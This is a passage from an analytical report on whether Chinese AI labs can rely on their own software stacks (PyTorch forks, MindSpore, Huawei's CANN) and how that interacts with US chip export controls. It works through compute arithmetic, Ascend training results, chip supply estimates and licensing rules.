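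Kaiyuanshe ranked the frameworks MindSpore and PaddlePaddle third and fourth among Chinese open-source projects in 2024. But Baidu's overall score fell more that year than any other leading Chinese company's, which Kaiyuanshe linked to Baidu's strategy and its view of open source. The score covers all of Baidu's projects, so it doesn't prove that PaddlePaddle is in decline. Still, before converting everything to PaddlePaddle, a lab would want to know that Baidu planned to support it for years.

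MindSpore has a more committed sponsor, because Huawei needs software for its own Ascend chips. But Huawei also supports PyTorch on those chips. A lab already using them could avoid converting its code to MindSpore by keeping its last working versions of PyTorch and torch_npu and repairing only what broke.

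## Whether software self-reliance weakens compute controls

A Chinese lab that maintained its own fork of PyTorch would still need accelerators to run it on, and compute controls limit how many it can get. Some critics argue that the controls drive Chinese developers away from NVIDIA's CUDA and so help Huawei build a rival to it. Supporters answer that China is so short of chips and memory that better software can't compensate.

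### The dispute over CUDA

The best-known critic is Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. In remarks prepared for an interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said that restrictions on American suppliers could leave Huawei a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). He warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G". Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

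The argument depends on developers improving a platform by using it. Engineers who work with CUDA find its faults, publish kernels for it and train colleagues, all of which makes NVIDIA's chips more useful to the next buyer. If Chinese labs can get only Ascend chips, their engineers do that work for Huawei's CANN instead, and Huawei can then offer customers in other countries a better product. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, similarly argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the United States is creating the competitor it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers.

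On the other side, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to close the gap with NVIDIA, because export controls on chipmaking equipment have left its manufacturer with an older process. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, considers memory the tightest limit for now.

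Both executives have commercial interests in the outcome. Huang said in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion, and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs. Mueller accuses the leading American labs of supporting controls to protect themselves from competition.

Huang's argument overlooks that Beijing also decides what Chinese companies buy. Mueller himself points out that China set up a $47 billion chip fund in 2024 and has discouraged its companies from using NVIDIA's products. The fund came after the first American controls, so it isn't evidence of what China would have done without them. But when Washington licensed some sales in 2026, Beijing held up many of the chips. The comparison with 5G is also loose, since the United States had no leading maker of mobile network equipment to protect, whereas NVIDIA dominates AI chips.

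The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Controls could deprive Chinese labs of a great deal of computing power this decade and still cause NVIDIA to lose the Chinese market in the next. Knowing what software contributes to a training run helps in judging the near-term effect.

### Calculating usable compute

The amount of arithmetic available for training is:

usable training compute = chips × peak speed of each chip × MFU × time

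Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the calculations the model requires. Software can raise it by keeping the chips supplied with data and reducing the time they wait for one another.

Engineers estimate MFU from how fast a system trains. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a common approximation of 6 × N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four when the system works out how to adjust it. So:

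MFU = 6 × N × tokens per second ÷ (chips × peak speed of each chip)

A 90-day training run on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 800 trillion operations a second, would perform about 1.87 × 10²⁶ operations at 30% MFU (100,000 × 8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds). That would be enough to train DeepSeek-V3 about 57 times.

| | Chips | MFU | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 30% | 1.87 × 10²⁶ |
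| Better software | 100,000 | 40% | 2.49 × 10²⁶ |
| More chips | 200,000 | 30% | 3.73 × 10²⁶ |

In this example, raising MFU from 30% to 40% adds the same computing power as 33,000 extra chips. That is a large gain, but matching the effect of doubling the chips would require an MFU of 60%. MFU also can't exceed 100%, while the number of chips has no such limit. The same software improvement gives more additional operations to a lab with more chips.

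The formula leaves out several ways in which software matters, including interruptions. The Beam model's developers reached 21% MFU during steady training but averaged 18% over all steps, because the system ran slowly after each restart. In the example, the same proportional loss would be like removing about 14,000 of the 100,000 chips. A run that fails completely wastes even more, and unreliable software makes both interruptions and failed runs more common.

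The formula also leaves out engineers' time. A lab that takes six months to convert its code to a new chip may end up with a good MFU, but its model is six months late. The formula doesn't measure the quality of the result either. A better model design can achieve the same performance with fewer operations, as DeepSeek showed with V3.

Software that makes Huawei's Ascend chips easier to program will also lead more labs to want them, giving Huawei more money and more reason to expand production. But buyers already want more chips than Huawei can supply, so extra demand does little to raise output in the short run.

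### Training on Ascend

Huawei has published the most detailed evidence that Ascend chips can train large models. Its 2025 paper on Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, reports training on 8,192 Ascend chips with a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of more than 50%. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) covers a harder case, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. Training reached an MFU of 30% on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

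Huawei's engineers had started from an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. They made most of the improvement by changing how the system scheduled work, moved data and used memory. For any given number of chips, the increase is equivalent to adding 59% more chips. According to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), many of the same methods raised a smaller model's MFU by 35% in relative terms, and the engineers could leave out some of the memory-saving techniques because that model needed less memory.

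Huawei got these results with a model it had designed to suit the chip. Ascend chips calculate quickly compared with how fast they move data, so Huawei simulated different designs and found that wider models, which do more arithmetic on each piece of data, kept the chips busier. The engineers also chose table sizes that suited the chip's matrix multiplication unit. Another lab might get a lower MFU if it moved a model designed for NVIDIA's hardware to Ascend.

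An MFU of 30% is respectable, and higher than the Beam model's 21% on NVIDIA's much newer B300. But a faster chip is harder to keep busy, and it can do far more useful work even at a lower MFU. The developers gave the B300's peak speed as 2,250 trillion operations a second, so at 21% it delivers about 470 trillion useful operations a second, compared with 240 trillion for the chip in the example above at 30%.

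Reports count computation differently, which makes such comparisons less certain. The Beam report leaves out the core of the attention calculation, in which the model compares tokens with one another, because it was only about 2% of the total. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes a model with 130 million parameters in which the same calculation was 26.5% of the total, so leaving it out would have lowered the reported MFU by more than a quarter.

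There is less evidence from outside Huawei. In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said was trained entirely on Ascend hardware with Huawei's MindSpore framework. The model has about 16 billion parameters, so training it was a much smaller job than training a leading language model. But it does show that a company other than Huawei could complete a full training run without NVIDIA's chips or PyTorch.

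DeepSeek fared worse when it tried to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. Chinese authorities had encouraged the attempt, and Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they couldn't complete a successful run. DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA's chips for training and used Ascend to run the model. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable performance, slow links between chips and inferior software. Because several faults were involved, it's impossible to say how much of the trouble better software alone would have prevented.

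DeepSeek has since adapted several of its tools to Ascend. If it trains V5 on those chips, as reported, that run will be a much stronger test of Huawei's software than GLM-Image was.

### Running finished models

Chinese chips can be good enough to run a model before they are good enough to train one. Answering a user's question takes only the first part of the training calculation, without the later part that adjusts the parameters. An operator can also divide users among many small groups of chips, so if one group fails, the others keep working. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, and one faulty chip can stop them all.

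A lab can therefore serve its users on Ascend and save its NVIDIA chips for training. This gives it more training compute without raising any chip's MFU. If a lab used 30% of its NVIDIA chips to serve users and moved all that work to Ascend, it could train on 43% more NVIDIA chips.

The line between training models and running them is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training system adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. Generating these attempts is much like serving users. The Beam developers note that training speed in their system also depends on how quickly completed attempts arrive. Chips that are only good at running models can therefore still help train them. For example, a lab could generate the attempts on Ascend chips and adjust the parameters on NVIDIA's.

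Hardware also limits how fast models can run. To generate each token, a chip has to read a large number of the model's parameters from memory, so slow memory limits its speed even if it calculates quickly. Better kernels can reduce unnecessary memory reads, but they can't make the memory faster.

### The opening of CANN

In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would make CANN open source. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said the following month that Huawei would open most of the software by the end of the year. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set, which translate programs into a form the chip can run, it would publish only the interfaces. Outsiders could connect their own tools to these parts but not rewrite them.

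Access to Huawei's Ascend code mainly saves labs time. An engineer who finds that a multiplication runs slowly on Ascend can rewrite the code responsible instead of waiting for Huawei to fix it. Other labs can also copy the methods in DeepSeek's published Ascend tools. Such work could raise MFU at many labs at once.

However, publishing code doesn't create experienced users. NVIDIA released CUDA in 2007, and developers have written an enormous amount of code, documentation and teaching material for it. Many Chinese AI engineers learned to program accelerators with CUDA. Many of them had little need to switch, because NVIDIA still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

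Huang's prediction fits this part of the evidence best. Huawei's customers can't freely buy NVIDIA's best products, which gives them a reason to fix CANN's faults. If their improvements made Ascend attractive to buyers elsewhere, the controls would have helped weaken CUDA's position. But Huawei first has to make enough chips to supply those buyers.

### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. The estimate already allows for Huawei's stockpiles of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), smuggled HBM and slower substitutes. HBM is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

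The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar figure using a different method. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. On those assumptions, Huawei's total computing power would still fall from 5% of NVIDIA's to 4% and then 2%, because NVIDIA is making more chips and faster ones.

Huawei's target was lower than the council's assumption. The company planned to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to people quoted in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Huawei's 910C chip contains two, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 of those chips. The target included dies already in stock.

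Software can't close a gap of this size. If Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA, its customers would have only 8% as much usable compute as NVIDIA's customers even if they achieved twice the MFU. These estimates leave out other Chinese chipmakers. The next largest, Cambricon, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but it needs the same scarce memory as Huawei and depends on the same manufacturer, SMIC.

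Analysts disagree about how much SMIC limits chip production. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that by the end of that year SMIC would have enough capacity to stop being the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend chips. It put SMIC's total advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's lines could sharply limit Cambricon, and in November 2026 Kok and colleagues reported that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity. These accounts can all be right if SMIC can supply Huawei but not everyone else.

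SMIC is also slower than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, while TSMC takes about three months for similar products, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. SMIC also gets fewer working dies from each wafer.

Sources agree more about memory. No Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume in November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei ships its own brand of HBM but has not said who makes it. The shortage has raised prices. Huawei increased the indicated price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report.

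In September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 by nine months, while admitting that supply couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to catch up gradually by 2030. After that, it thinks the main limit will be the chips themselves, which it expects to remain three to four years behind NVIDIA's.

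A national shortage doesn't rule out one very large training run. If Huawei produced 800,000 chips in a year, the 100,000 in the example would be an eighth of the total, and the government could direct those chips to a single lab. That would leave the other labs with fewer chips and the country with less capacity for experiments and for serving users. Better software would matter most to the other labs, because they couldn't buy more chips.

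### What Chinese labs can buy or rent

American policy on selling chips to China changed twice in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain advanced chips and began to consider applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the chip must be on sale in the United States, supply there must be sufficient, and making chips for China must not take factory capacity away from American customers. The buyer must also show that it has adequate security, and an independent American laboratory must test the chip.

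NVIDIA received licences to sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, in China, but it sold few. Shipments to customers based in China brought in less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to EconoTimes. The company said Chinese restrictions prevented it from selling all the H200s its licences covered. Kok and colleagues report that by late November NVIDIA had stopped shipping the chip to China, and Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong.

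Chinese companies could also rent NVIDIA chips in other countries, which supplied about 30% of their AI computing power. The November 2026 rule restricts that too. As Morrison Foerster explains, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it handles. NVIDIA's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

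That is less than 1% of the chips in the example, so the rule affects far more than the largest training runs. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded many American customers from this requirement.

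Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the loss of access could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. A lab that lost 30% of its chips would have to raise its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 30% to about 43% to keep the same usable compute. Huawei raised MFU on its mixture-of-experts system from 18.9% to 30%, so a gain of that size is possible, but a lab that has already tuned its software will find it much harder.

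Smuggling adds an unknown amount to the legal supply. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates, partly from trade statistics, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted NVIDIA chips have reached China. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. Smuggling doesn't explain all of the difference, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sends them. The category also includes ordinary servers, though the high average prices suggest that many of the servers contained AI chips.

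Licensed, rented and smuggled NVIDIA chips all run on CUDA. When Washington closes one of these channels, it reduces China's computing power but, as Huang rightly argues, also gives Chinese engineers a stronger reason to learn CANN. The chip estimates suggest that the loss of computing power matters more for the next few years.

### AI-written code for other chips

CUDA's advantage rests largely on the human labour that went into it, so AI systems that write low-level code could reduce that advantage. Early results for Huawei's chips were poor. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) tested seven language models on writing kernels for chips from NVIDIA, Huawei and Google, and found that they did badly on platforms with little code in their training data, such as Huawei's CANN.

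*AscendKernelGen* (2026) tested a model on fairly complex kernels for Ascend before and after training it on Ascend code. Before the training, none of the kernels it wrote compiled. Afterwards, it produced a kernel that compiled for 95.5% of the tasks and a correct one for 64.3%. Huawei's decision to open CANN should help developers improve such models by giving them more examples to train on.

*ForgeTrain* describes a more ambitious project, in which AI systems developed whole training frameworks for NVIDIA's H100 and for Ascend. A framework could inflate its reported MFU by overstating how much arithmetic the model needed, so the researchers checked the figures. They counted the operations for each part of the model, confirmed that their method gave the known total of 3.207 billion operations per token for an H100 model, and then applied it to the Ascend models.

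The models were small, however. Those for Ascend had 130 million and one billion parameters, few enough to fit on a single chip. The hardest part of DeepSeek's work was moving data among thousands of chips without leaving them idle, and a small model hardly tests that. AI systems also need real hardware to test their code, so a lab short of Ascend chips would have to divert some from other work.

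If AI becomes good at converting CUDA code for other chips, it will weaken part of each side's case. A lab could leave CUDA with much less effort, so selling NVIDIA chips to China would no longer keep Chinese developers on it for long. Supporters of controls could rely less on the months that Chinese labs lose converting their code, but AI-written code would do little to weaken their argument about chips and memory.

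### If the United States withheld PyTorch

If the US government found a way to stop new versions of PyTorch from reaching China, the lab with 100,000 chips could still run its existing copy as before, so its MFU would not change. If engineers had to interrupt a run for two weeks to replace blocked sources of downloads and updates, the usable compute in that 90-day period would fall by 16%, from 1.87 × 10²⁶ to 1.58 × 10²⁶. The lab would suffer that loss only once, whereas losing 16% of its chips would also reduce the compute available for every later run.

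The lab would miss improvements in later versions, and the loss would grow over time. Many of these improvements are for new American chips, which the lab can't legally buy anyway. For new Ascend chips, Huawei already writes most of the necessary code in its own extension, and Chinese companies could afford to maintain the rest.

Withholding PyTorch could even help Huawei in the long run. The same PyTorch program can run on NVIDIA's chips or, with some changes, on Huawei's, which makes it easier for a Chinese lab to leave CUDA and to return to it later. If Chinese developers moved to a fork they designed mainly for Huawei's Ascend chips, fewer of their programs would run well on American hardware. NVIDIA would then find it harder to win them back if Washington later allowed more sales.

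That would be the outcome Huang fears, and the United States would gain little computing advantage in return. His argument is therefore stronger against restricting PyTorch than against restricting chips. Advanced chips are scarce and China can't yet make enough substitutes, but it can copy PyTorch for free.

Private technical help is more like chips than open-source software is, because a lab can't copy it from a public site. NVIDIA's engineers helped with the second version of DeepEP, which frees another 14% or 15% of an H800's processing units for calculation. But DeepSeek published the result, so a ban on such help would also have deprived American labs of the faster library.
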